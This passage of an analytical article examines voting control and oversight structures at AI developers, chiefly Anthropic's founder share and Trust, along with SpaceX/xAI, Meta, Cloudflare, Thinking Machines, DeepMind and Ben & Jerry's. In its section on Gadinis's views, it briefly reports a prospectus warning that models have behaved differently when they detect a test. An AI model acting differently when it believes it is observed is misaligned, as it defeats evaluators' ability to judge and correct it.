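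Each founder casts 1.6% of the total vote through these shares. The seven together cast 11.2%, and the Class F share brings them to 61.3% when they agree. A founder who loses the vote inside Founder LLC can still vote his or her own shares the other way, but three dissenters would have 4.8% of the total vote, too little to change the result.

The gap between the founders' ownership and voting power will probably widen. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. If they gave away 80% of their current holdings, they would keep about 340 million shares, around 5% of the Class A stock, but Founder LLC would still cast 50.1% of the votes.

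### What the founders' majority controls

On a board of seven, the founders choose the three directors whom the Trust does not. Anthropic warns public investors, who buy Class A stock, that they cannot change the outcome of a director election "regardless of how they vote".

The founders cannot change the charter on their own, because directors elected by the Trust can refuse to propose an amendment. They also cannot sell the company on their own. The board and then the stockholders must approve a sale, and either can block it.

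Bylaws are a weaker point, because stockholders can amend them without the board. Unless Anthropic's documents prevent it, Founder LLC could adopt a bylaw requiring five of seven directors to agree before dismissing the chief executive. Four directors elected by the Trust would then be one vote short. Many listed companies guard against such changes by requiring two-thirds of the votes for a stockholder amendment to the bylaws. If Anthropic has such a rule, the founders would need about one in seven of the remaining votes in addition to their 61.3%.

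The Trust's majority of four of the board's seven seats is also less secure than it appears. Sharma (2026) found in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that the charter imposes additional approval requirements for one of the Trust's seats. Jesse Fried explained in The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) that this lets a committee the founders control help to overrule one of the Trust's appointments, which he thought diluted the Trust's power.

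If a dispute leaves one of the Trust's four seats empty, the Trust has three directors, the same number the founders can choose. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive broke ties. If that rule survived, the chief executive, who is a founder, would decide every question on which the two groups split. A similar vacancy had already occurred by accident, when Jay Kreps left in May 2026 and the Trust did not fill his seat for months.

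The listing rules do little to offset this, because Anthropic is a controlled company and so is exempt from some of them. Reuters attributes that status to the Trust's power over the board. The status does not seem to depend on the founders' majority, so the exemptions could outlast the Class F share. Anthropic uses the exemptions to seat Daniela Amodei on the committee that nominates directors, which would otherwise consist of independent directors.

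### Changing or removing the Trust after the listing

Before the listing, a supermajority of stockholders could end the arrangement, and the combined vote required had risen to 85%. The rule that replaced this one is the least clear part of the new structure. Libnanews notes that the Class T stock has its own conditions for amendment but does not give them. thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, but he does not say what vote this would take. The other press accounts of the prospectus do not mention a percentage either, so it is unclear whether the 85% requirement survived.

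Arithmetic can narrow down the answer, but the result depends on whether the Class F share counts in the vote. It might not, because the trust agreement excludes it from at least one other calculation, used to determine which investors may sue to enforce the trust.

| If the combined vote still needs 85% | Class F counts | Class F does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' votes, if they agree | 61.3% | 22.4% |
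| Everyone else's votes | 38.7% | 77.6% |
| Can everyone else override the Trust without the founders? | No | No |
| Portion of the other votes the founders need | 61% | 81% |

On either basis, investors can no longer remove the Trust against the founders' wishes. The founders and employees can't remove it by this route alone either. With Class F counted, employees would have to supply 23.7% of all votes, which would take nearly half of the Class A stock. It seems very unlikely that about 5,300 employees own that much.

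Thezvi's reading conflicts with an unchanged 85% vote unless Class E adds a very large number of votes. The new documents may contain a separate route in which the founders and employees vote as groups and public investors have no part. The old charter had a similar route, although it included the investors. Class E would make sense in such a vote because it carries no profits, counts only on special matters and disappears together with the founders' share. Thezvi may instead have been thinking of the contested board seat, which would be a much smaller power than abolishing the Trust. His conclusion is plausible, but the features that other accounts describe do not establish it.

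If he is right, the listing reversed the Trust's position. Before it, founders needed the consent of most of the large investors to get rid of the Trust, and those investors might well have refused. Now the founders would need the consent of their own staff. At OpenAI in 2023, more than nine in ten employees signed a letter supporting the chief executive within three days of his dismissal. Requiring employee consent would protect the trustees only if the staff agreed with them.

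### What non-voting partner stock does to a coalition

Taking the vote away from Google and Amazon makes it harder for investors to outvote the founders, because it raises everyone else's share of the votes, including the founders'. Suppose a company has 100 shares, of which the founders own 10, business partners own 40 and other investors own 50. If all the shares vote, the partners and other investors have 90% of the votes and can pass a resolution that needs 85%. If the partners' shares have no vote, the other investors have 50 of the remaining 60 votes, or 83.3%, and the founders can block the resolution.

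The effect weakens as the partners sell. If they sell 20 shares to unaffiliated buyers, those shares regain their votes, and outside investors hold 70 of the 80 voting shares, or 87.5%. At Anthropic, the founders' 1.68 billion shares would fall to 15% of the Class A stock once there were about 11.2 billion Class A shares, roughly 50% more than after the offering. The founders' charitable gifts could make this happen sooner. If the Class F share counts in an override, none of this matters while that share exists. Otherwise, the founders can protect the Trust from investors only temporarily.

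### Who can enforce the trust agreement

According to Sharma, an investor or group that believes the trustees are breaking their own rules must also meet a threshold to sue. They must have held at least 10% of the relevant voting shares continuously for a year, and must keep that much until the lawsuit ends. The calculation leaves out the Class F share and any shares the trustees own. On the figures above, 10% is about 750 million shares, more than three times what any founder holds.

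The company, the voting trustees and the holder of the Class F share can sue without meeting this test. Founder LLC can therefore take the trustees to court, but a pension fund with 2% of the stock cannot. The fund could still sue the directors for failing to balance profit against the public benefit, which at a listed company requires shares worth only $2 million.

### When founders leave

Founders must be continuing founders to vote in Founder LLC, however many shares they own. The word "continuing" suggests that a founder who left the company would lose the vote, but press summaries omit the exact conditions, which are in the company's documents. The number of votes needed for a majority falls as the group shrinks.

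| Eligible founders | Votes needed to direct the Class F share | Possible tie |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | None |
| 6 | 4 | 3 to 3 |
| 5 | 3 | None |
| 4 | 3 | 2 to 2 |
| 3 | 2 | None |

If only three founders remained, two of them would control 50.1% of the votes. If Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela were among the three, they could decide every general stockholder vote.

The arrangement begins to end when fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days. Anthropic takes the share back without paying for it 450 days later, so the whole process lasts at least 540 days, about a year and a half. If the share keeps its vote in the meantime, a single remaining founder might control the majority for most of that time. Other events, including the dissolution of Founder LLC, can also end the arrangement.

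The Class F share has no time limit. Some companies end founders' extra votes on a set date, such as ten years after listing, but Anthropic's founders can keep theirs for as long as three of them qualify, which could be decades. thezvi expects the share to last beyond the point when Anthropic thinks AI will have transformed the world. If that forecast is right, the succession rules will govern a very different company from today's.

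After Class F ends, Class A holders elect the directors whom the founders used to choose, and the Trust keeps its own seats. The board also becomes staggered, with three groups of similar size serving three-year terms. KSL notes that large American companies have mostly moved away from staggered boards this century, towards electing all directors every year.

The staggered board adds little protection while the Trust elects the majority, since a hostile buyer could win every Class A seat and still be outvoted. It would matter if the Class T rights ended, because a buyer would then have to win two annual elections to take four of the seven seats. Delaware law also limits the removal of staggered directors without cause, so the Trust's freedom to replace its own directors would depend on how the charter words its right to remove them.

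Anthropic has also planned for the Class T stock passing to somebody who does not share its mission. According to the filing, directors would still have to follow "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose", and the aim of such planning is to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". This protection is weak, because the duty is lenient and the new holder would choose most of the directors who apply it. Unless the charter sets a higher threshold, those directors could also propose dropping the public benefit purpose, and a majority of the votes could approve it.

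### Anthropic's reasons and the objections

Anthropic's prospectus justifies the structure by describing the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It warns that the structure may lead to decisions that conflict with investors' financial interests over any period, and that the interests of the founders and the Trust may differ from those of other stockholders. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, citing CNBC, adds that Anthropic knows of no direct precedent for the arrangement among public companies and expects it to make an unwanted takeover harder.

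The need for a founder share is less obvious than that case implies. The Trust already elected a majority of the board, so a hostile buyer could not have taken control by purchasing Class A stock. The share protects against stockholder votes on the remaining seats, on stockholder proposals, or possibly on the Trust itself. Protection from a vote on the Trust benefits the founders if they trust their own judgment more than the market's. The share also protects them from the trustees, a benefit that the prospectus's language about stewardship does not emphasize.

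The arrangement still has a reasonable defence. Seven people share the vote, whereas one man holds it at each of SpaceX and Meta. A founder who wanted to abandon the mission would have to persuade three others, and the Trust's directors could still resist them. Under the first draft, the structure's safety would have depended on a handful of part-time trustees who had repeatedly failed to fill their seats. The seven have also stayed together for more than five years, but that unity weakens the check they provide on one another, because founders who have never split are unlikely to supply the four dissenters needed to vote a proposal down.

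Protos objects that public shareholders cannot vote to change the arrangement and so must trust in the founders' fitness. Sharma is more concerned with everyday commercial pressure. He imagines a safety team that wants more testing while customers have been promised delivery, and asks who can insist on the delay if the chief executive objects. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy partly addresses this. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision on whether the company has adequately assessed a model's risks. The board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the risk report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI systems already make the same risks unavoidable.

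That approval gives the trustees a veto, the closest they come to deciding anything about a model directly. But it covers only one line of argument, and the company can rewrite the policy, as it did in February 2026 when it dropped its commitment to pause. Sharma recommends that boards decide in advance who can impose a pause, what would end it and what happens to managers who ignore it. He also suggests that before each launch the finance chief model a 90-day delay, to find out whether the company could afford to pause.

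Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, is more favourable to the structure. He argues that it can protect the company's promise of trustworthy AI but cannot fulfil it alone (Gadinis 2026, *Berkeley Law professor*). Directors whom the Trust elects can put the public interest first and wait out a fall in the share price. The law has also moved in their favour. In July 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery confirmed in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park* that directors of public benefit corporations, unlike those of ordinary corporations, have no duty to focus solely on stockholders' wealth.

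He doubts that trustees and outside directors will have the information they need. In the corporate scandals he cites, from Equity Funding in 1973 to FTX in 2022, insiders knew of the problem well before outsiders did. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models have behaved differently when they detect a test, that its monitoring does not cover every deployment, and that it may lose sight of its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. Trustees and outside directors cannot object to something the company has not noticed. Anthropic is working on independent evaluation, which would help with this more than any change to the votes.

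*Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026) is an interview for the legal publication Lawfare with Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor who studies stakeholder governance and unequal voting rights. He discussed what could make a commitment to safety last when it is in stark tension with profit. The Class F share makes the founders' control last, but its terms don't oblige them to vote for safety, so it protects the commitment only if they keep it.

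### A founder-backed decision that the Trust opposes

Suppose the founders want to release a model and the trustees think it is too dangerous. If the risk report depends on the argument about competitors' systems, the trustees can withhold approval. Otherwise they have to work through the board, where four directors loyal to the Trust could outvote the other three and order a delay. The trustees can replace any of the four who refuses to vote for one, though for one seat they may need an approval that the founders can influence. If that seat were empty, the vote could tie three to three, and the release would probably go ahead.

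Public investors could not stop a product launch. Without the founders, they cast at most 38.7% of the votes, and stockholders cannot vote to order the board to hold back a product anyway. No attorney general has the role that Delaware's and California's have at OpenAI, because Anthropic was never a charity. Courts would apply the lenient standard for directors' decisions to a lawsuit over the balance between profit and public benefit, and the case would take far longer than a launch.

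Dismissing the chief executive would be a harder test of the founders' power. If four directors voted to remove Amodei, Founder LLC could not reinstate him, however many votes it had, for the same reason that Gorman could not appoint himself at Westech. It would have to change the directors, and those four would be the Trust's appointees. The founders could then win only by using whatever override they and the employees have, or by relying on staff threatening to leave, as Altman did. Both depend on the same 5,300 employees, so the trustees would need to convince them at least as much as the directors.

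## Founders who hold the votes: SpaceX and xAI, Meta, Thinking Machines

Anthropic's seven founders share their votes, and the Trust elects most of the company's board. Other AI developers leave control with one person and have no separate overseer. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, and Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta. Their control comes from shares that carry ten votes each. Mira Murati, who briefly replaced Altman at OpenAI in 2023, reportedly has a deciding vote on the board of her own company, Thinking Machines Lab.

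### SpaceX and xAI

xAI, which makes the Grok models, began in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's equivalent of a PBC, and Nevada records show that it had dropped the status by May 2024. It bought Musk's social media company, X, in March 2025, and SpaceX, his rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing that June, describes these as deals between companies "under common control". A public purpose is easy to drop when one person has the votes to remove it.

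The Class A shares that SpaceX sold to the public carry one vote each. Class B shares carry ten, and Musk holds more than 90% of them. After the listing, he held about 82% of the votes and about 46% of the shares. About a fifth of all the votes come from 1.3 billion Class B shares that he can already vote but that become fully his only if SpaceX meets certain performance and other conditions.

Class B holders, voting alone, elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, so on a board of eight they would fill five seats. Musk also has enough votes overall to elect the rest. Under the charter, only a majority of the Class B votes can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director. Fortune (2026) reported on a letter in which the California pension fund CalPERS and two New York officials objected that "as a mathematical matter" Musk can lose his job only by voting against himself.

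Lucian Bebchuk, a Harvard law professor, called the clause "not common" in the Miami Herald's *SpaceX filing grants Elon Musk unprecedented governance control*. Controlling owners usually leave dismissal to the board and rely on their power to replace the directors. Directors elsewhere could therefore dismiss a founder and put someone else in charge until he replaced them. SpaceX's directors can't do that, because its charter contains the kind of provision that Gorman lacked at Westech.

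Musk could keep this protection with a far smaller stake, because it depends only on Class B. Other people held about 477 million Class B shares at the listing. If they kept them, Musk would need slightly more than 477 million for a majority of the class, and those shares would be about 3.6% of the company. With about 22% of all the votes, he could still elect most of the directors and veto his own dismissal. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) objected that the Class B right to elect directors lasts as long as a single share of the class exists.

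Class B shares normally become Class A when sold, but they keep their ten votes if they pass to family members or certain trusts, so Musk's heirs could inherit control of the board. The prospectus describes the dismissal rule as protecting only Musk by name, so a new chief executive would not automatically have the same protection. SpaceX warns that finding a successor could be "lengthy and uncertain".

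SpaceX is also a controlled company and plans to use some of the resulting exemptions. It does not expect its pay and nominating committees to consist entirely of independent directors, and its board may lack an independent majority.

### The effect of Texas incorporation

SpaceX became a Texas company on February 14, 2024, according to its *Texas Certificate of Conversion* (2024). It had been a Delaware company since 2002. Gill Whitehead of the Oxford Internet Institute recounts in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future* that Musk moved it after a Delaware court voided his Tesla pay package, a ruling later overturned.

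Texas law let SpaceX write bylaws that make it hard for shareholders to challenge Musk. To sue directors on the company's behalf, shareholders must hold 3% of the shares, worth about $53 billion at the listing price. Apart from Musk, the only holder of that size in the prospectus is a group of investment funds run by Antonio Gracias, a SpaceX director. Smaller investors could combine their holdings to reach 3%, but they would then need specific facts showing fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers to overcome a legal presumption in the directors' favour.

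A shareholder who wants to put a proposal to a vote must also hold 3% for at least six months and solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. The other shareholders together hold about 18% of the votes, so none of them can meet the 67% requirement without asking Musk for his vote.

The bylaws send most disputes to the Texas Business Court or, if another court refuses to transfer a case there, to arbitration. They also rule out jury trials and class actions. Law professor Ann Lipton says in TechCrunch's *Forget ‘TechnoKing’* (2026) that in most cases "there isn't going to be a lawsuit". She may be right about most investors, but lawyers quoted in Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* expect challenges to the bylaws and think SpaceX could face an impractical number of separate arbitrations. SpaceX claims that investors must bring even federal securities cases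 in the Texas court, but acknowledges that this is untested. The 3% threshold has some support, since a federal court has enforced a similar rule at another Texas company.

### Meta's non-voting shares

Zuckerberg controls 60.6% of Meta's votes (Dina, 2026, *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan*) but owns only about 13% of the company (*Elon Musk’s Plan to Keep Complete Control of SpaceX After Its Public*, 2026). Meta's directors can dismiss him, but he can then replace them.

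Zuckerberg's ten-vote shares have no expiry date. Meta has told investors that if he still controls the company when he dies, control may pass to a successor he has designated. A shareholder proposal, reproduced in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, asked the board to move to one vote per share within seven years or another period it could justify. Zuckerberg's votes alone can defeat such a proposal.

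Selling shares threatens Zuckerberg's control, because ten-vote shares lose their extra votes when he sells them. If he held all the ten-vote shares, he would lose his majority once his stake fell to about 9.1%. On October 21, 2026, Meta announced a plan to get around this limit by giving every shareholder one new nonvoting Class C share for each share they owned. Zuckerberg could then sell Class C shares without losing any votes.

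According to a complaint shareholders later filed, he first asked for 20 Class C shares per existing share, along with a pay package. A committee of three directors called that "excessive". The table shows why the number of Class C shares matters, assuming they are worth as much as the others.

| Class C shares issued per existing share | Zuckerberg's stake if he sells all his Class C shares | Smallest stake that keeps a majority of the votes |
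|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 9.1% |
| One | 6.5% | 4.5% |
| Twenty | 0.6% | 0.4% |

Under the final terms he could sell a fifth of his Class C shares at once, for about $24 billion, and the rest would be restricted. He wanted the money partly to pay a wealth tax proposed in California. Meta has defended the plan as a way to raise money for AI data centres without changing the balance of votes.

Two union pension funds and two individual investors sued on October 27. They allege that Zuckerberg "bullied" the committee by threatening to leave California and to block any issue of new voting shares to pay for Meta's plans. They call the first threat empty, because the tax would apply to anyone who lived in the state on January 1, 2026. The second threat, if he made it, was more serious, because Meta was planning very large spending on AI and he could obstruct one way of paying for it while asking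 for a personal benefit. No court has ruled on these allegations.

By mid-November there were ten lawsuits, and the lead plaintiffs included the California teachers' pension fund CalSTRS, according to Fakti.bg's *Meta Blocks Zuckerberg’s Billion-Dollar Scheme*. The Delaware Court of Chancery originally set a hearing for January. On November 18 Meta agreed, subject to the court's approval, not to issue the shares while the case continues. The trial is due in April 2027.

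Meta was in a similar position in 2016, when it proposed non-voting shares and stockholders sued, arguing that a board committee "did not bargain hard" with Zuckerberg (Fortune, 2016). Meta dropped the plan in 2017. A deal lawyer writing for The Legal 500 expects a different result this time because the charter already gives Zuckerberg his votes, whereas Cloudflare's founders were about to lose their majority.

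### Cloudflare: control added after listing

Matthew Prince and Michelle Zatlyn founded Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites, and kept a majority of its votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Their voting power peaked at 60% in 2021 and had fallen to 50.3% by June 2026. At the past rate of decline, they would have lost their majority by December, according to the National Law Review's *In re Cloudflare*.

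Their plan would have split each ten-vote share in two, giving the founders an ordinary share with one vote and a preferred share with nine votes but almost no economic value. Cloudflare would then have issued a non-voting share for every ordinary share, as Meta proposed. The founders could have sold their ordinary and non-voting shares and kept nine-tenths of their votes. Lawsuits described in Bloomberg Law's *Cloudflare’s Restructuring Draws Legal Challenges From Investors* (2026) claimed that the founders could have kept control with stakes as low as 2%.

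Since 2025, section 144 of the Delaware Code has protected deals of this kind if a committee of disinterested directors approves them in good faith and without gross negligence. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the change in February 2026 but noted that judges could still act on breaches of duty, according to Bloomberg Law's *Delaware Corporate Law Reform Fueled by Musk Upheld* (2026). Cloudflare's committee seemed to follow a careful process. It hired its own lawyers and bankers, met 18 times in six months and kept hundreds of pages of records.

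But the evidence also showed that committee members and the founders used the messaging app Signal with messages set to delete themselves, although lawyers had warned them to expect litigation. One member used an AI chatbot to research only the benefits of founder control. The committee then hired Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a management professor it knew favoured unequal voting rights, as its expert. Another member told Prince at a dinner in Lisbon, without authority, that the committee would come round to the founders' position. When the committee's next offer fell short, Prince threatened to resign and called the member a liar.

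The founders had enough votes to pass the plan themselves. Holders of at most 17.7% of the other votes supported the parts that went to stockholders. On October 16, 2026, Vice Chancellor Laster blocked the deal. He agreed with the company's reading of the statute but found a reasonable probability that the committee had not acted in good faith. His order was preliminary, so it did not settle whether anyone breached a duty.

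Sonnenfeld and Steven Tian attacked the court in a Fortune article, *Cloudflare's appeal won't fix what's broken in Delaware's Chancery Court* (2026). Sonnenfeld had an interest in the case, because the judge had treated his hiring as evidence against the committee. But the concern that judges may second-guess a formally correct process has a basis, and Laster himself cleared the way for an immediate appeal. The question on appeal is whether a longstanding test of directors' good faith survives the 2025 reform (Rutz, *Del. Judge Backs Cloudflare Appeal Over Founder Control*, 2026). By November 19 Cloudflare had asked the Delaware Supreme Court to revive the plan (Cedar News, *Cloudflare Asks Top Delaware Court to Revive Stock Restructuring*, 2026).

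A ruling for Cloudflare would also help Meta's directors, whose committee faces similar accusations. Delay hurts Cloudflare's founders because once their votes fall below half, they will need support from other stockholders, most of whom withheld it the first time.

The lawyer at The Legal 500 concludes from the two cases that founders should put control in the charter before they sell the first public share, so that buyers can factor it into the price. Musk and Anthropic's founders did this, and no stockholder can claim to have bought shares under different rules.

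### Thinking Machines: a deciding vote on the board

Supervoting shares give a founder power over directors, and Mira Murati reportedly also has extra votes as a director of Thinking Machines Lab. Palazzolo and Mascarenhas reported in The Information (*Thinking Machines Lab CEO Has Unusual Control in Andreessen-Led Deal*) that the terms of a $2 billion investment gave her one more board vote than all the other directors combined. On a board of five, she would have five votes and the others four. The rule covers decisions such as accepting a takeover offer or dismissing executives, according to Palazzolo's *VCs Are Giving AI Founders Ever More Leverage*. The founders' shares also carry 100 times the votes of ordinary ones, according to the encyclopedia entry *Thinking Machines Lab*.

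Together the two rules would protect her from both of the usual ways to dismiss a chief executive. The other directors could not outvote her, and investors could not easily replace her without her co-founders' support. Nnamdi Okike, a venture investor, told Fortune (2025) that a board vote like hers "invalidates the core function of the board". He expected such votes to remain rare because investors would not agree to them.

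In January 2026 Murati dismissed Barret Zoph, a co-founder and the chief technology officer, and named Soumith Chintala to replace him. Five people left that week, four of them for OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*. A second co-founder was among them, and a third had gone to Meta the previous autumn, so half of the six founders had left. The company was then trying to raise money at a $50 billion valuation, and the departures reportedly unsettled investors.

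It is unclear whether Murati needed her deciding vote to dismiss Zoph, since chief executives can often dismiss other executives without asking the board. The rule would have stopped directors from overruling her, but it could not stop researchers from leaving, and a competitor was ready to hire them, as Microsoft had been during the OpenAI crisis. Staff at OpenAI got their chief executive reinstated by threatening to leave, whereas the departures from Thinking Machines weakened a chief executive whom the board could not overrule.

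It is not publicly known whether the rule still applies. New investors often renegotiate such terms, and a company that has lost half its founders has less power to refuse them.

### The case for founder control and the case against

Musk made a moderate version of the case in early 2024, when he wrote that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI unless he had about 25% of its votes. He wanted to be influential, "but not so much that I can't be overturned". At SpaceX he holds more than three times that share of the votes, and a clause prevents anyone from overturning him.

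Whitehead, a critic of founder control, concedes that the logic behind it "is not without reason". Most of the banks that failed in the global financial crisis met the criteria for good governance on paper, and short-term market pressure can discourage innovation. AI developers spend heavily for years before they see a return. A founder who can't lose his job can make such investments quickly and accept losses that ordinary investors would punish. If a model looked dangerous, Zuckerberg or Musk could delay it without worrying about a shareholder revolt.

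Nobody can make them delay it, however. The same rule protects both a founder who gives up revenue for safety and one who ignores his safety staff. Whitehead objects that these companies make individual judgment "the appropriate final line of defence", although their technology could affect people who own no shares. The argument from speed therefore depends almost entirely on who the founder is and who inherits or buys his votes.

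Founders' supporters can argue that a large stake disciplines a founder better than directors do, because he loses more than anyone if the company fails. The argument is reasonable for Musk, who owns almost half of SpaceX. It is weaker at Meta, and the plans at Meta and Cloudflare would have weakened it further by letting founders take out billions of dollars without giving up votes.

Investors can also pay less for the shares or refuse to buy them. Whitehead doubts that this works for the largest companies. Nasdaq now lets big new listings into one of its main indexes after 15 trading days instead of three months, so funds that track the index have to buy almost immediately, whatever they think of the charter. Some pension funds are asking instead for a sunset, which would end the extra votes after a fixed period. A sunset would leave the founder free to make long-term bets early on and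 give shareholders a way to remove him later. But it would fix the date years in advance, before anyone can know how powerful the company's models will be when the votes expire.

### What outside law still constrains

Courts can stop a founder from using control to enrich himself at other stockholders' expense, as the Cloudflare order shows, but they are much less useful against bad business decisions. Meta's stockholders sued in 2018 over its handling of users' privacy, seeking $8 billion from Zuckerberg and other current and former executives and directors. The parties settled at the start of the second day of trial in 2025, according to DLA Piper (2025). The defendants denied all wrongdoing in the *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), and Zuckerberg kept his job and his votes.

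The next test will probably come in Texas. Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger* reported that the two companies each set up a special committee of directors in October 2026, after Musk called a merger between them a "good idea". Musk runs both companies and owns a different proportion of each, and any amount that one overpays would go to the other's shareholders. Texas law lets SpaceX ask a court at the outset whether its committee is independent. If the court finds that it is, anyone who later challenges the committee's independence will need new facts, and at Cloudflare the facts that mattered came out only after stockholders had sued.

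## Oversight bodies under a corporate owner: DeepMind and Ben & Jerry's

No separate body can overrule Musk or Zuckerberg. The founders of DeepMind, an AI lab in London, and Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream maker in Vermont, wanted such a body when they sold their companies to much larger ones. Google promised DeepMind an ethics board in 2014, then discussed stronger oversight for years without agreeing to it. Unilever, the consumer goods group, signed a contract in 2000 that gave Ben & Jerry's a board, most of whose members Unilever could not choose or dismiss. That board lasted 25 years before the owner forced out its independent members.

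### DeepMind's ethics board

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. The founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, asked for two conditions, that Google not use the lab's technology for military purposes and that an ethics board oversee it. Google never published the board's membership. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk describes a meeting of the ethics board at SpaceX, which Musk attended as a member and left thinking the board was worthless. The board does not seem to have met again in that form.

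The promise may have had some legal backing. In 2019 The Economist's magazine 1843 reported that DeepMind and Google had a confidential Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which would put an ethics board in charge of any artificial general intelligence the lab created. Neither company published the agreement, and there is no sign that anyone tried to enforce it. As described, it covered a technology DeepMind had not yet built, so it gave the board little to do in the meantime.

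The founders then tried to turn the lab into a more independent company. Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal in May 2021 that they had proposed a legal form used by nonprofits, because they thought no single corporation should control powerful AI. Her 2024 book on DeepMind and OpenAI describes a plan for a "global interest company" with independent directors. Google would have kept funding the research and received a licence to use it.

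Google called off the talks in 2021, and Hassabis told staff in April of that year. Olson reported that a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of the lab's work. DeepMind had little power to insist on anything else. It lost £477 million in 2019, and its owner wrote off a £1.1 billion loan the same year. The founders could have resigned, but Google would still have owned the lab.

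In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined division. The division answers to the management of Google's parent, Alphabet, where Larry Page and Sergey Brin held a little over half the votes in 2025 through shares that carry ten votes each. In 2024, ten years after the sale, about 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter, reported by TIME, that objected to military contracts and asked for a new governance body to prevent them. The founders had asked for much the same things. In February 2025 Google removed from its published principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance.

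### What Unilever agreed to in 2000

By 1999 Ben & Jerry's stock had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, and potential buyers were interested. The founders, Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield, had long used the company to promote progressive causes. Fried and Reiter, who read the documents clause by clause, describe a deal that divided power by subject.

| Subject | Independent board | Unilever |
|---|---|---|
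| Seats | Nine of 11, filled by the independent directors themselves | Two, including the chief executive's |
| Chief executive | Consultation in good faith with one or two directors | Makes the appointment |
| Finance and operations | No authority | Primary responsibility, along with anything not given to the board |
| Social mission | Primary responsibility | Its chief executive works with the board |
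| Brand | Can block the chief executive on new products, product standards, marketing and trademark use | Runs the business within those limits |
| Charitable giving | Divides up the money | Must keep contributing for at least ten years |

Ben & Jerry's had become a close corporation, a type of company whose shareholders may, under Vermont law, restrict the board or do without one. Its board had "only those powers and functions expressly granted to it". It could not hire staff, set a budget or dismiss the chief executive. It could use its power over the brand only when a majority reasonably found an action inconsistent with the brand's "essential integrity".

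The independence of Ben & Jerry's board depended on a promise that Unilever could not remove an independent director unless a majority of the independent directors asked for it in writing. Ronald Soiefer, then Unilever's chief counsel, said that this permanence set the deal apart, adding, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." His remark appears in the *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief that the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the company's charity, and former directors filed against Unilever.

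### The decision to leave the settlements

For two decades the Ben & Jerry's board and Unilever settled their disagreements in private. In 2008, by the board's account, the chief executive proposed closing the plant in Waterbury, Vermont, and Unilever dropped the idea after the directors objected. The directors also kept genetically modified ingredients out of the ice cream.

The board and its corporate owner broke publicly over Israel. Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's there under licence since the late 1980s, including in the occupied West Bank. In July 2020 the board told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements. Israeli law bars a company from refusing to sell in some places while selling in others, so Zinger could hardly stop selling in the settlements alone. On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence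 when it expired at the end of 2022.

Ben & Jerry's board had authority over the mission, but the chief executive Unilever had appointed controlled the company's website. The chief executive had the announcement include a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement", against the board's wishes. The directors told NBC that this was not their position.

Most of the cost fell on Unilever. More than 30 American states had laws against boycotts of Israel, and at least six ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. Fried and Reiter put the immediate fall in Unilever's market value at almost $10 billion, while Gioino (2026), in Fortune's *Harvard Law*, gives a loss of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. Neither figure isolates the effect of the boycott, because Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time. Its chief executive, Alan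 Jope, announced his retirement in September 2022, but he had also lost a bid for the drug company GSK's consumer business, and an activist investor had joined his board.

In June 2022 Unilever settled a lawsuit by Zinger, whose licence to sell Ben & Jerry's ice cream would have expired in six months. The settlement gave him permanent rights to sell it in Israel and the West Bank under its Hebrew and Arabic names. Fortune (2022) reported that Ben & Jerry's directors voted 5–2 to sue, with Unilever's two appointees opposed. The board asked the court to stop the transfer, but Unilever replied that the deal had already closed.

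Unilever settled with the board that December. It promised to respect the directors' authority and to pay $5 million to human rights groups chosen by their chair, Anuradha Mittal. The following year it agreed to give $2 million a year for at least ten years to support Palestinian almond farmers. The directors could still bargain after losing on the licence because they had a legally enforceable contract, which DeepMind's founders do not seem to have had.

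### How the owner replaced the board

The settlement soon led to new disputes. Mittal chose two groups that supported boycotting Israel, Unilever refused to pay them, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. In November the board sued again, alleging that Unilever had blocked its statements on Gaza and threatened to dismantle the board (Fortune, 2024). It later added claims that Unilever had suppressed criticism of President Trump and, in 2025, removed the chief executive, David Stever, for cooperating with the board.

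Unilever denied censoring the company and said Stever had resigned voluntarily. According to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, Unilever had not consulted the directors about him in good faith, as the merger agreement required. Even if the directors are right, the agreement entitled them only to be consulted about the chief executive's job, without a vote. Directors have little power to make a chief executive follow their mission when someone else can dismiss that person.

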